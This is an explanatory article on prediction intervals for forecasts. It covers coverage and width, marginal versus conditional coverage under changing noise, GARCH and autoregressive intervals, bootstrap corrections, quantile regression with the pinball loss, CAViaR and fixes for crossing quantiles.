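# Directly Estimated Prediction Intervals: Methods, Coverage Tests and Changing Noise

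## What does a prediction interval promise?

A prediction interval is a range of values, issued before an outcome occurs, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, an electricity company might forecast that tomorrow's peak demand will lie between 21 and 25 gigawatts with probability 90%. Forecasters of inflation, river flow and retail sales also issue intervals, because a single number doesn't show how wrong it may be. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand but needs a range to weigh the risk of paying to store unsold goods against the risk of turning customers away.

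Write Y for the outcome, L and U for the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α for the probability of a miss (an outcome outside its interval) that the forecaster accepts. The claim is then

P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 1 − α

and 1 − α is the nominal coverage. A 90% interval has α = 0.1.

People often mistake a prediction interval for a confidence interval. Suppose a commuter has timed 100 journeys to work, which average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 and look normally distributed. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run average, which is fixed but unknown to the commuter, runs from about 29 to 31 minutes. A 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's journey runs from about 20 to 40 minutes. If the commuter times 10,000 journeys instead, the confidence interval shrinks to about six seconds either side of the average, but the prediction interval hardly changes because journey times still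 vary as much from day to day.

With n past values and noise variance σ², the error in estimating the average has variance σ²/n. The error in predicting one new value has variance σ² + σ²/n, because the new value brings its own noise. The prediction interval is therefore always wider than the confidence interval for the average, as a note from the standards body ASTM explains. The central limit theorem makes an average of many values nearly normal even when the data are not, but a teaching note from Worcester Polytechnic Institute warns that it does not apply to a single future value. A normal formula applied to skewed data therefore gives a wrong prediction interval however large the sample. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments in which even experts confused the precision of an estimate with the variability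 of individual outcomes.

### Coverage, width and the choice of ends

The probability in the definition refers to repeated sampling. If we repeatedly draw a sample, compute a 90% interval and observe one new value, about 90% of the intervals will contain their new value. A single interval either contains its outcome or misses it, so checking a forecaster requires a record of many forecasts. The share of outcomes in that record that fall inside their intervals is the empirical coverage, which rarely equals the nominal figure exactly. Even if a forecaster's 90% intervals are perfect and the misses are independent, there is about a one-in-eight chance that 219 or fewer of 250 outcomes (87.6%) will fall inside.

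Chatfield reports that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, so they contain the outcome less often than their stated probability. One reason is that forecasters commonly judge the size of future errors from how well a model fits the same data they used to choose and estimate it, which makes those errors look smaller than they are likely to be. Forecasters may also choose the wrong model, or the process behind the data may change after they fit the model.

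Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, point out that an interval containing every possible value has 100% coverage but is uninformative. They therefore report the average width, the mean of U − L, beside the coverage, and prefer methods whose coverage reaches 1 − α but exceeds it by as little as possible. Narrowing intervals tends to lower their coverage. The interval score combines width and coverage in one number by adding a penalty for each miss to the width.

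Many intervals can have the same coverage. An equal-tailed interval leaves probability α/2 on each side, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, where a quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with the given probability. A shortest interval is the narrowest range that reaches the nominal coverage. The two are the same for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but they can differ considerably for a skewed one. For example, if a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from about half a minute to 30 minutes and leaves out the very short waits, which are the most likely. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23 minutes.

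Forecasters mostly use the equal-tailed interval, even though the shortest interval looks better on this example. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, recommend the equal-tailed interval for practical reasons. Its ends are quantiles, which statisticians know how to estimate and score. It also stays equal-tailed under a change of scale. If a forecaster computes the equal-tailed interval for the logarithm of sales and converts both ends back, the result is the equal-tailed interval for sales. The shortest interval lacks this property. They also proved that, for wide classes of distributions, no scoring rule exists under which a forecaster always does best by reporting the true shortest interval.

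Counts need care with any type of interval, because even a perfect forecaster of small counts may show more than the nominal coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a variable that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different ranges satisfy the definition of an equal-tailed 80% interval, from [1, 2], which covers 80% of outcomes, to [0, 3], which covers all of them.

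The stated coverage also applies to only one value at one horizon. Chatfield gives the example of a company that forecasts sales for each month of the coming year, with a separate 95% interval for each month. The chance that sales fall outside the interval in at least one month is much more than 5%, and would be 46% if misses were independent across months. A forecaster who wants a 95% chance that all twelve values fall inside needs a joint prediction region, which is wider.

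A forecaster can build a prediction interval in two ways. One is to estimate the outcome's entire probability distribution, called a distributional forecast, and use its quantiles as the ends of the interval. Dewolf and colleagues put Bayesian methods and ensembles (sets of models with pooled predictions) in this category. The other is to estimate the interval directly. Quantile regression learns each end as its own function of the inputs, and conformal prediction sets the width from a model's errors on held-out data. A fitted distribution gives an interval at every level, but a wrong assumption about its shape causes errors in the ends. Direct estimation assumes less about the shape but gives intervals only at the levels the forecaster asked for.

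### Marginal and conditional coverage

A promise about frequency depends on which forecasts one counts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the point with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, with a range meant to hold 95% of the time. Marginal coverage averages over all patients who might walk in. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the clinic, the doctor can be wrong about every one of them, right about everybody else, and still reach 95%. Conditional coverage requires 95% for each kind of patient the doctor can tell apart. In symbols, with X for what the forecaster knows about the case and C(X) for the interval, the two requirements are

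marginal: P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

conditional: P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

An interval that meets the conditional requirement also meets the marginal one, because an average of numbers that are all at least 95% is at least 95%. The converse does not always hold, as the example of the doctor's young patients shows.

In a time series, the past takes the place of the patient's age and symptoms. *ResCP* (2025), a paper on conformal prediction for time series, defines the ideal as coverage of at least 1 − α given every past value of the series and of the related variables up to the forecast date.

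In a simple example, outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 in calm periods and 3 in noisy ones, and each kind occurs half the time. An interval of ±c covers a normal outcome with standard deviation σ with probability 2Φ(c/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A forecaster who uses the same interval in every period and wants 90% coverage overall needs the average of 2Φ(c) − 1 and 2Φ(c/3) − 1 to be 0.90, which gives c = 3.85. A forecaster who knows which kind of period is coming can use ±1.645 standard deviations each time.

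| | Fixed interval | Interval set to the noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | ±3.85, covers 99.99% | ±1.645, covers 90% |
| Noisy periods | ±3.85, covers 80% | ±4.93, covers 90% |
| Coverage over all periods | 90% | 90% |
| Average width | 7.70 | 6.58 |

Both forecasters achieve the promised marginal coverage exactly, so each will record about 100 misses over 1,000 periods. With the fixed interval, almost all the misses fall in the noisy half, where one outcome in five lies outside the interval. In the calm half, only about one in 8,500 does. The fixed interval is more than twice as wide as it needs to be in calm periods, which is why it is also wider on average than the other forecaster's interval.

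Narrowness alone does not lead to conditional coverage, though. A forecaster who wanted only the smallest average width at 90% marginal coverage would issue intervals of about ±2.04 in calm periods and ±4.22 in noisy ones. The average width falls to 6.27, and coverage is 96% in calm periods and 84% in noisy ones. When coverage is 90% in both, raising it by a point requires less extra width in calm periods than in noisy ones, so this forecaster raises coverage in calm periods and lowers it in noisy ones, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

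Marginal coverage can also change when the mix of situations changes. If noisy periods go from half the time to 80% of it, the fixed interval's overall coverage drops from 90% to 84%, although nothing has changed within either kind of period. The interval set to the noise level still covers 90%. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, states the general rule that conditional coverage still holds after a change in the mix of situations as long as the outcome's distribution within each situation stays the same.

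### When the noise changes

Noise is heteroskedastic if its size changes with the inputs or over time, and homoskedastic if its size is constant. The fixed interval can still be right when noise is heteroskedastic. If calm and noisy periods alternated at random and nobody could tell beforehand which was coming, ±3.85 would be the right 90% interval given everything the forecaster knew.

Large movements usually come with some warning, because they tend to follow other large movements, of either sign, while small ones tend to follow small ones. Benoît Mandelbrot noted this pattern, called volatility clustering, in market prices in 1963. The direction of tomorrow's price change may be close to unpredictable even when its likely size is not. River flows, electricity demand and forecast errors in general can show the same pattern, which lets a forecaster widen the interval before the next large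 movement.

Persistence also makes the fixed interval's failures predictable. Suppose that in the two-noise-level example each period has a 95% chance of having the same noise level as the one before. After a miss, the forecaster is almost certainly in a noisy spell, and the chance of another miss is 19%. After a hit, the chance of a miss is 9%. If the interval is set to the noise level, the chance is 10% in both cases. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, credits Christoffersen, his former student, with seeing that correct intervals must miss at the right rate and that, for forecasts one step ahead, nobody should be able to forecast the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most of the literature assumed constant noise even where the data plainly contradicted it, and tested only the average miss rate.

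Bank supervision in the late 1990s shows why the timing of misses may matter. Under American rules that took effect in January 1998, banks with large trading books estimated each day the loss they had a 1% chance of exceeding, in effect a one-sided 99% interval. Supervisors counted the days among the last 250 on which the loss was worse. Four or fewer kept the bank's capital requirement at its lowest multiple, and ten or more raised it to the highest. A bank with accurate estimates would expect 2.5 such days. The count ignored timing, so four in one turbulent fortnight, when the bank would need the capital, were as acceptable as four spread over the year. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, warned that interval forecasts that ignore changing variance can be right on average but wrong at any given time.

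The gap persists in current forecasting systems. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested three time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without refitting. The models produced 80% intervals for daily bike rentals in the Washington area up to 16 days ahead. Average coverage was between 78% and 82%, which would pass most evaluations, but coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts sometimes fell below 60%. If misses were independent, chance alone would typically move a 100-forecast average by about four points. Misses in overlapping forecasts cluster even when the intervals are good, so these drops are weaker evidence of poor intervals than their size suggests. But forecast errors were markedly larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage varied with the seasons, which is hard to attribute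 to chance.

Barber and colleagues recount proofs that a method can guarantee coverage in every situation, without assumptions, only if its intervals have infinite expected length. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) describes a range of less strict requirements, from marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases, to the right coverage within more and more groups of cases. In the example with two noise levels, two groups, calm and noisy, are enough, provided the forecaster can tell in advance which group the next period belongs to.

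## How is an interval read off a forecast distribution?

In the distributional approach, the forecaster chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal, for the next value given the past, and estimates its parameters from the data. The interval runs from the α/2 quantile of the fitted distribution to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood. Any setting of the parameters gives a probability density to each value that actually occurred, and the forecaster picks the setting that makes the product of those densities largest. If the forecast for period t is normal with mean μ_t and variance σ_t², this amounts to minimising the sum over all periods of

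½ [log σ_t² + (y_t − μ_t)² / σ_t²]

The fraction grows when the variance is too small for the errors that occurred, and the logarithm grows when the variance is larger than necessary. A constant variance minimizes the criterion when it equals the average squared error. The three models below can all use this criterion, but they differ in how the mean and variance depend on the past.

### An autoregression with constant noise

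An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values. With one lag it is

Y_t = c + φY_{t−1} + ε_t

where the errors ε_t are independent and normal with mean 0 and constant standard deviation σ. Take a series that fluctuates about 100 with φ = 0.7 and σ = 2, the settings that Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, used for one of their nine simulated processes. If the latest value is 106, the forecast for the next is 100 + 0.7 × 6 = 104.2, and the 90% interval is 104.2 ± 1.645 × 2, or about 100.9 to 107.5.

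The interval widens further ahead because errors accumulate. The forecast error k steps ahead has variance σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2k−2)), so the interval is ±3.3 at one step, ±4.0 at two and ±4.3 at three. It levels off at ±4.6 because the effect of each error fades. If φ were 1, the series would be a random walk and the interval would widen without limit. Similar formulas exist for ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which also use past errors and can model the changes in a series instead of its level. In all these models the width depends on the horizon but not on recent events, so the next interval is as wide after a jump of ten standard deviations as after a calm spell.

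### A variance that follows the last shock

GARCH models (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which Bollerslev proposed in 1986 as an extension of Engle's ARCH model of 1982, let the variance move. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1), the variance depends on the last squared error and the last variance:

σ_t² = ω + a ε²_{t−1} + b σ²_{t−1}

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated one process with ω = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.85. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − a − b) = 2, which gives a 90% interval of ±2.33 around the mean forecast. Suppose the variance is at that level when an error of four standard deviations arrives. The squared error is 32, so the next variance is

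0.1 + 0.1 × 32 + 0.85 × 2 = 5.0

and the next interval is ±3.68. If the model is right, a forecaster who kept the ±2.33 interval would cover only about 70% of outcomes in that period. The extra variance then fades by 5% a period on average, since a + b = 0.95, and takes about 14 periods to halve.

### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

A neural network can replace both formulas. It takes recent values and other inputs, such as temperature or the hour of the day, and outputs μ_t and σ_t². The forecaster trains it on the likelihood criterion above. The variance can then depend on any of the inputs, whereas in GARCH(1,1) it depends only on past errors.

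Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, combined the two approaches for share prices. A linear formula gives the mean, and a recurrent network, which carries memory from one period to the next, gives the variance. They fitted both parts together using the likelihood criterion.

A network flexible enough to fit its training data almost perfectly leaves only tiny errors there, so optimising the criterion gives a variance that is far too small for new data. Forecasters commonly guard against this by stopping training when the criterion no longer improves on held-out data.

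### Simulation and ensembles

For forecasts two or more steps ahead, no simple formula gives the interval when the variance changes over time. In a forecast made on Monday, Wednesday's variance depends on Tuesday's error, which is still unknown, so Wednesday's forecast distribution is not normal even if each day's error is normal. The forecaster therefore simulates a path by drawing an error for the first period, computing the value and the next variance, drawing the next error with that variance, and continuing to the last period. After a few thousand paths, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated values at each horizon are the ends of the interval. Parrella and Wu used 2,000 paths for each interval, although they were forecasting the volatility of returns over the coming days, not the price.

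Ensembles account for uncertainty about the network's weights. The forecaster trains several networks from different random starting points and pools their distributions. The pooled variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks forecast means of 20, 22 and 24, each with a standard deviation of 2, one network gives a 90% interval of ±3.3 around its mean, while the pooled distribution gives 22 ± 4.2. The pooled interval is wider because the networks' means differ.

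The interval's width depends on how the forecasts are combined. If the forecaster averages the three lower ends and the three upper ends, the result is 22 ± 3.3, and the disagreement between the forecasts does not affect the width. Ebrahim and colleagues combined three classical methods by averaging quantiles, and note that this gives a narrower distribution than pooling when the methods disagree.

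### The wrong shape and the wrong variance

An interval read off a fitted normal distribution has the wrong coverage when the errors are not normal, however long the series. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, simulated series in which nine errors in ten were small and the rest were upward jumps of about 9. The standard deviation of these errors is about 3.2, so a nominal 95% interval extends about 6.2 either side of the forecast, and nearly every jump falls above it. Coverage one step ahead was 89.8% with 25 observations, 90.3% with 50 and 90.2% with 100. In the longest series, 9.8% of outcomes fell above the interval and almost none below.

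The wrong shape can also produce too much coverage. When Pascual and colleagues used 100 observations with exponential errors, which can rise far above their mean but fall only a little below it, the nominal 80% interval covered 88.6% of outcomes. Of the rest, 0.9% fell below the interval and 10.5% above it, instead of 10% on each side.

One remedy is to draw the simulated errors from the model's own past errors instead of a normal distribution. Parrella and Wu tested this on simulated returns with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. With the model fitted to 250 observations, coverage of nominal 95% intervals for volatility over the next five days rose from 88.4% with normal draws to 91.4% with draws from past errors.

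A wrong rule for the variance concentrates the misses in particular periods, as in the GARCH example above. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, compared the two kinds of mistake on the 3,003 mostly business and economic series of the M3 forecasting competition. Their model has heavy-tailed errors whose size grows with the level of the series, and they removed each feature in turn. For 98% intervals, the scaled interval score (lower is better) was 15.9 with both features, 16.1 with normal errors and 19.8 with errors of constant size. On these series, at least, letting the size of the errors grow with the level mattered much more than giving them heavy tails.

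### Parameters treated as known

Even with the right family and the right variance rule, the forecaster has only estimates of the parameters. A plug-in interval uses these estimates as if they were the true values, and it tends to be too narrow.

Suppose the commuter from the earlier example has timed only ten journeys, with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 (dividing by n − 1). Maximum likelihood divides by n, which gives 4.74, so the 90% plug-in interval is 30 ± 1.645 × 4.74, or 22.2 to 37.8 minutes. If journey times are normal, intervals built this way from ten observations cover a new value only 83% of the time, because the formula doesn't allow for the average being slightly off or for the standard deviation, which may be too small.

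In this case an exact answer exists. Write m for the sample average and s for the standard deviation with n − 1. The ratio

(Y − m) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the true mean and variance. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, and its 95% quantile with nine degrees of freedom is 1.833. The exact 90% interval is therefore 30 ± 1.833 × 5 × √1.1, or 20.4 to 39.6 minutes, about 23% wider than the plug-in interval. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace this interval to Ronald Fisher in 1935.

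They also report that, under regularity conditions, the coverage error of the plug-in method shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 journeys the commuter's plug-in interval would cover 89.3%, so ten times the data cuts the shortfall from seven points to 0.7. In forecasts many steps ahead, the error can still matter at much larger sample sizes. For example, a forecaster with 50 values from a random walk with constant drift estimates the drift from 49 changes, with an error variance of σ²/49. Forty steps ahead, the drift error is multiplied by 40, which adds about 33σ² to the 40σ² from future noise. A 95% interval that omits this error covers about 85%.

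Most models have no exact formula like the commuter's, but the forecaster can measure the shortfall by simulation. Tian and colleagues describe bootstrap calibration, a method Beran proposed in 1990. The forecaster generates an artificial sample from the fitted model, refits the model to it, draws an artificial new value from the original fit, and records the quantile of the refitted distribution at which that value falls. After many repetitions, the forecaster can see which quantile new values exceed 5% of the time. For the commuter's ten journeys it is the 97.9% quantile, so the upper end of the interval should be there instead of at the 95% quantile. With this adjustment, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n² under similar conditions.

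Pascual and colleagues used a bootstrap that accounts for both the shape of the errors and the uncertainty of the parameters. They rebuilt the series many times from resampled errors, re-estimated the parameters each time, and forecast from the latest observed values. In the series with jumps, the bootstrap raised coverage of the 95% interval with 100 observations from 90.2% to 93.6%. The gain was smaller in an autoregression with normal errors, where only the parameters were uncertain. For nominal 80% intervals three steps ahead, coverage with 25 observations was 70.0% for the standard interval and 73.3% for the bootstrap. The bootstrap starts from the same short sample, so any errors in the first estimates carry over. It also requires refitting the model many times, which Parrella and Wu judged too computationally demanding for their network.

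### Automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series by updating estimates of its level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving the most weight to recent values. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) matched each variant to a statistical model, which let software choose among variants by likelihood and compute intervals. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a 2014 post on his blog Hyndsight, Rob Hyndman recalls that he and his co-authors found these intervals too narrow, with nominal 95% intervals covering only 71% to 87% of held-out values. He explains that standard intervals usually account for the random errors but not for uncertainty in the parameter estimates. They also leave out the possibilities, raised by Chatfield, that the model is wrong or that the process changes.

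The M3 results of Smyl and colleagues show the same shortfall. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell between the forecast 5% and 95% quantiles, which should be 90%. The last column shows their Bayesian extension of exponential smoothing, which averages over parameter values that are plausible given the data instead of using a single estimate.

| M3 series | Automatic exponential smoothing | Automatic ARIMA | Bayesian model |
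|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79% | 73% | 85% |
| Quarterly | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Monthly | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| All, including other series | 85% | 83% | 86% |

The Bayesian model helps most on the yearly series, which are the shortest. On quarterly series, its intervals have lower coverage than those from automatic exponential smoothing, so allowing for uncertain parameters doesn't close the coverage gap by itself. It also takes 368 seconds to run on average, against 0.3 for automatic exponential smoothing.

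Simulations help separate the causes. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) reports a test on 10,000 series from a known ARIMA process. Coverage was just below nominal when the software was given the correct form of the model, and noticeably worse when it had to choose the form from the data. Ebrahim and colleagues found that, averaged over nine processes, the classical methods under-covered with 24 observations but reached or exceeded nominal coverage with 96 or more. Coverage on the monthly M3 series, which have 66 to 144 observations, is still three or four points below nominal. This is probably partly because real series can change their behaviour after the forecaster fits the model.

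### What the full distribution offers

Because intervals at every level come from the same fitted distribution, a 95% equal-tailed interval always contains the 80% one. The distribution also gives, for example, the chance that demand will exceed a power station's capacity. Simulated paths give intervals for totals, such as sales over a whole quarter. By contrast, TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model that Google released in August 2026, gives only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so its widest interval is 80%. Its quantiles can also come out in the wrong order, so Ebrahim and colleagues sorted them before use.

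A correct assumption about the distribution's shape also reduces the amount of data needed. With 250 past errors, only two or three lie beyond the 1% quantile, so an estimate based on ranking the errors is very uncertain. If the errors are normal, the forecaster can instead compute the quantile from their mean and standard deviation, which use all 250 values. This method reaches the same precision with roughly a quarter of the data.

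Structure in the mean can help in the same way if there is enough data to estimate it. Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic ARIMA's point forecasts were 21% to 24% more accurate than those of TimesFM-3 on simulated seasonal ARIMA series with at least four yearly cycles. With only two cycles, the automatic classical methods fell back on models without a seasonal pattern, and these cases were their worst failures.

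## How can the two ends of an interval be learned without a distribution?

A forecaster can estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles directly to get a 90% interval without choosing a family of distributions. Quantile regression estimates a quantile as a function of the inputs, much as ordinary regression estimates a mean. It replaces the squared error that ordinary regression minimizes with a loss whose expected value is smallest at the chosen quantile. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced the method for linear models. It also proposed estimators, built on the method, that are about as precise as least squares when the errors are normal and much more precise for many other error distributions.

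### The pinball loss

Write τ for the level of the quantile, so that τ = 0.95 for the upper end of a 90% interval. If the forecast is q and the outcome is y, the pinball loss is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. A forecast that is too low therefore has 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

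To see why the expected loss is smallest at the quantile, raise the forecast q by a small amount h. The loss grows by (1 − τ)h if the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q), where F is the outcome's cumulative distribution function. It shrinks by τh if the outcome is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q). The expected change is

(1 − τ)h F(q) − τh (1 − F(q)) = h (F(q) − τ)

This is negative as long as F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the τ-quantile. The argument works for a distribution of any shape. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives a version of it with derivatives and traces the use of such asymmetric losses back at least to Edgeworth in 1888.

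The same thing happens with a small sample. Suppose the commuter's last five journeys took 24, 27, 30, 33 and 46 minutes, and they want the 75% quantile. The penalty is 0.75 for each minute a journey runs over the forecast and 0.25 for each minute it runs under.

| Forecast | Cost of journeys below it | Cost of journeys above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.75 | 21.00 | 21.75 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 14.25 | 16.50 |
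| 33 | 4.50 | 9.75 | 14.25 |
| 36 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| 46 | 17.50 | 0 | 17.50 |

The total is smallest at 33, the fourth of the five values. If the longest journey had taken 90 minutes instead of 46, the mean would rise from 32 to about 41, but the best forecast would still be 33, because it depends only on how many outcomes fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

### Two fitted lines make an interval

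With inputs x₁ to x_d, quantile regression in its linear form assumes that

q_τ(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

and picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the pinball losses over past observations. For a 90% interval the forecaster does this twice, at τ = 0.05 and at τ = 0.95. The two fits have their own coefficients, so the distance between them can change with the inputs. (The sum of their two pinball losses is, up to a constant factor, the interval score.)

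In the earlier example with two noise levels, let the input x be 0 in calm periods and 1 in noisy ones. Koenker points out that with a single 0-or-1 input the problem splits in two, and the solution is the sample quantile within each group. With enough data, the upper line is therefore 1.645 + 3.29x and the lower line is −1.645 − 3.29x. The forecaster gets the interval that matches the noise level in each period without assuming that the noise is normal or estimating a variance.

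For a time series, the inputs can be the series' own past values. Koenker describes this model, quantile autoregression, which he developed with Xiao in 2006. If the slopes are the same at every quantile level, it is an ordinary autoregression with constant noise. If they differ, the interval's width depends on the latest value. Suppose the lower end is 36.7 + 0.6y and the upper end is 23.3 + 0.8y, where y is the latest value. At y = 100 the interval runs from 96.7 to 103.3, as in the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.7 and σ = 2. At y = 106 it runs from 100.3 to 108.1, which is about 18% wider.

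### Quantiles that depend on their own past

A linear function of the latest value cannot widen the interval after a large movement in either direction, which is what volatility clustering calls for. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, dealt with this by letting the quantile depend on its own previous value. CAViaR stands for conditional autoregressive value at risk, and value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a small stated probability, such as 5%. It is the lower end of a 90% interval for the return, with the sign reversed. One of their four specifications, the symmetric absolute value model, is

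V_t = β₁ + β₂V_{t−1} + β₃|y_{t−1}|

where V_t is the value at risk for day t and y_{t−1} is the previous day's return.

For General Motors shares, the 5% fit gave β₁ = 0.18, β₂ = 0.895 and β₃ = 0.113, with returns in percent. Suppose the value at risk is 3.0% and the share moves by 1.2%, up or down. The next value is 0.18 + 0.895 × 3.0 + 0.113 × 1.2, which is again 3.0%. If the share moves by 10% instead, the next value is 4.0%. The increase then shrinks by about a tenth a day, halving in about six days.

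The equation resembles GARCH(1,1), and one of the other specifications is exactly right for data from a GARCH(1,1) process whose scaled errors always have the same distribution. In such a process every quantile is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so they all move together. CAViaR fits each quantile separately, so the extremes can behave differently from the rest of the distribution. In the specification that treats rises and falls differently, the 5% value at risk of the S&P 500 share index grew by 0.29 points for each point the index fell and by 0.04 for each point it rose.

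This flexibility makes the optimisation harder. Because each quantile depends on the one before, the loss can have many local minima. For the symmetric model, Engle and Manganelli drew 10,000 random starting points, kept the ten with the lowest loss, and ran two search algorithms in turn from each.

Lacava (2026), in *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers*, extended CAViaR with a component driven by the value at risk of other influential shares. Lacava applied the model to 29 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 2008 to 2025. The new component accounted for at least 20% of total tail risk and improved forecasts on later data.

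### Combining several point forecasts

Forecasters often have several point forecasts of the same quantity and no intervals for any of them. Quantile regression averaging uses the point forecasts as the inputs of a quantile regression. For the price of electricity in a given hour, with forecasts f₁ to f_M from M models, the fitted quantile is

q_τ = b₀ + b₁f₁ + … + b_M f_M

Suppose the fit on past prices combines two models' forecasts, f₁ and f₂, into −2 + 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ for the 5% quantile and 2 + 0.5f₁ + 0.7f₂ for the 95% quantile. If both models forecast a price of 50, the interval runs from 43 to 62. If both forecast 80, it runs from 70 to 98, which is wider because past errors were larger when prices were high.

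Unlike a pooled ensemble, this interval doesn't automatically widen when the models disagree. Its width, 4 + 0.3f₂, depends only on the second forecast. No linear function of the forecasts can measure the size of a disagreement regardless of its direction, so the forecaster would have to add that size as another input.

*Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) credits Weron and Nowotarski with the method and notes that it achieved top results in a 2014 energy forecasting competition. But the method doesn't always reach the nominal coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) tested 80% intervals on a balancing market, where electricity trades close to the time of delivery. Averaging noticeably improved the coverage of every quantile regression model, but even then only the random forests (averages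 of many decision trees) reached 80%. For 40% intervals, all the models came close to the target without averaging, and it made little difference.

### Networks with one output per quantile and horizon

A neural network can replace the linear function and predict many quantiles at once. To forecast each of the next 24 hours at nine quantile levels, it needs 216 outputs, and the forecaster trains it on the sum of their pinball losses. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes a widely known design that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2017. A recurrent encoder network summarises the history of the series, and a decoder network turns the summary into the quantiles for every horizon.

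Because the network learns the quantiles for each horizon directly, it doesn't need the simulated paths that GARCH models require to forecast more than one step ahead. But its outputs don't describe how errors on different days are related, so a forecaster cannot derive a 90% interval for a week's total from the 90% intervals for its seven days.

### When quantiles cross

In the autoregression above, the lower end has a slope of 0.6 and the upper end a slope of 0.8. The two lines meet at y = 67, and below that value the lower end is above the upper end. Two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere, although it may be far from any value the series takes. Statisticians call it quantile crossing when the estimate of a higher quantile is below that of a lower one. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a share's opening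 price, with forecasts of 95, 105 and 100 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These cannot all be quantiles of one distribution, because the 0.9 quantile is below the median.

Quantiles can cross when they are fitted separately, because nothing keeps them in order and estimation errors can push neighbouring ones past each other. Crossing becomes more common as a forecaster estimates more levels. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that when many levels are fitted separately to heteroskedastic data, more than 80% of observations can have at least one adjacent pair in the wrong order. A single 90% interval needs only the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are far apart, so crossing mostly occurs with unusual inputs.

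The simplest fix is to sort the values, which turns 95, 105 and 100 into 95, 100 and 105. *A PyTorch Framework* objects that sorted quantiles no longer minimise the loss used to fit them. Sorting can raise the loss at a single level, but it never raises the total. Swapping two crossed values lowers the sum of their pinball losses by the difference in levels times the gap between the values, whatever the outcome, which is 0.4 × 5 = 2 in the example. If the opening price is 102, the losses at levels 0.5 and 0.9 add up to 3.3 before the swap and 1.3 after it.

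Another fix is to build the order of the quantiles into the model. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) has a network output the lowest quantile and a series of increments. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), makes each increment positive, and each quantile is the lowest one plus all the increments up to its level. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) instead starts from the average of the quantiles and adds non-negative gaps between them. Song and colleagues enforce the order in an extra layer just before the output, which works with any network. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) applied this method to solar power.

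Forecasters can also estimate all the levels together. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) adds a crossing penalty to the loss. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) uses a Bayesian model that pulls neighbouring quantiles towards each other. This model almost eliminated crossing in the fitted quantiles and gave consistently better forecasts than separate fits, probably because the estimate of each quantile uses information from the others.

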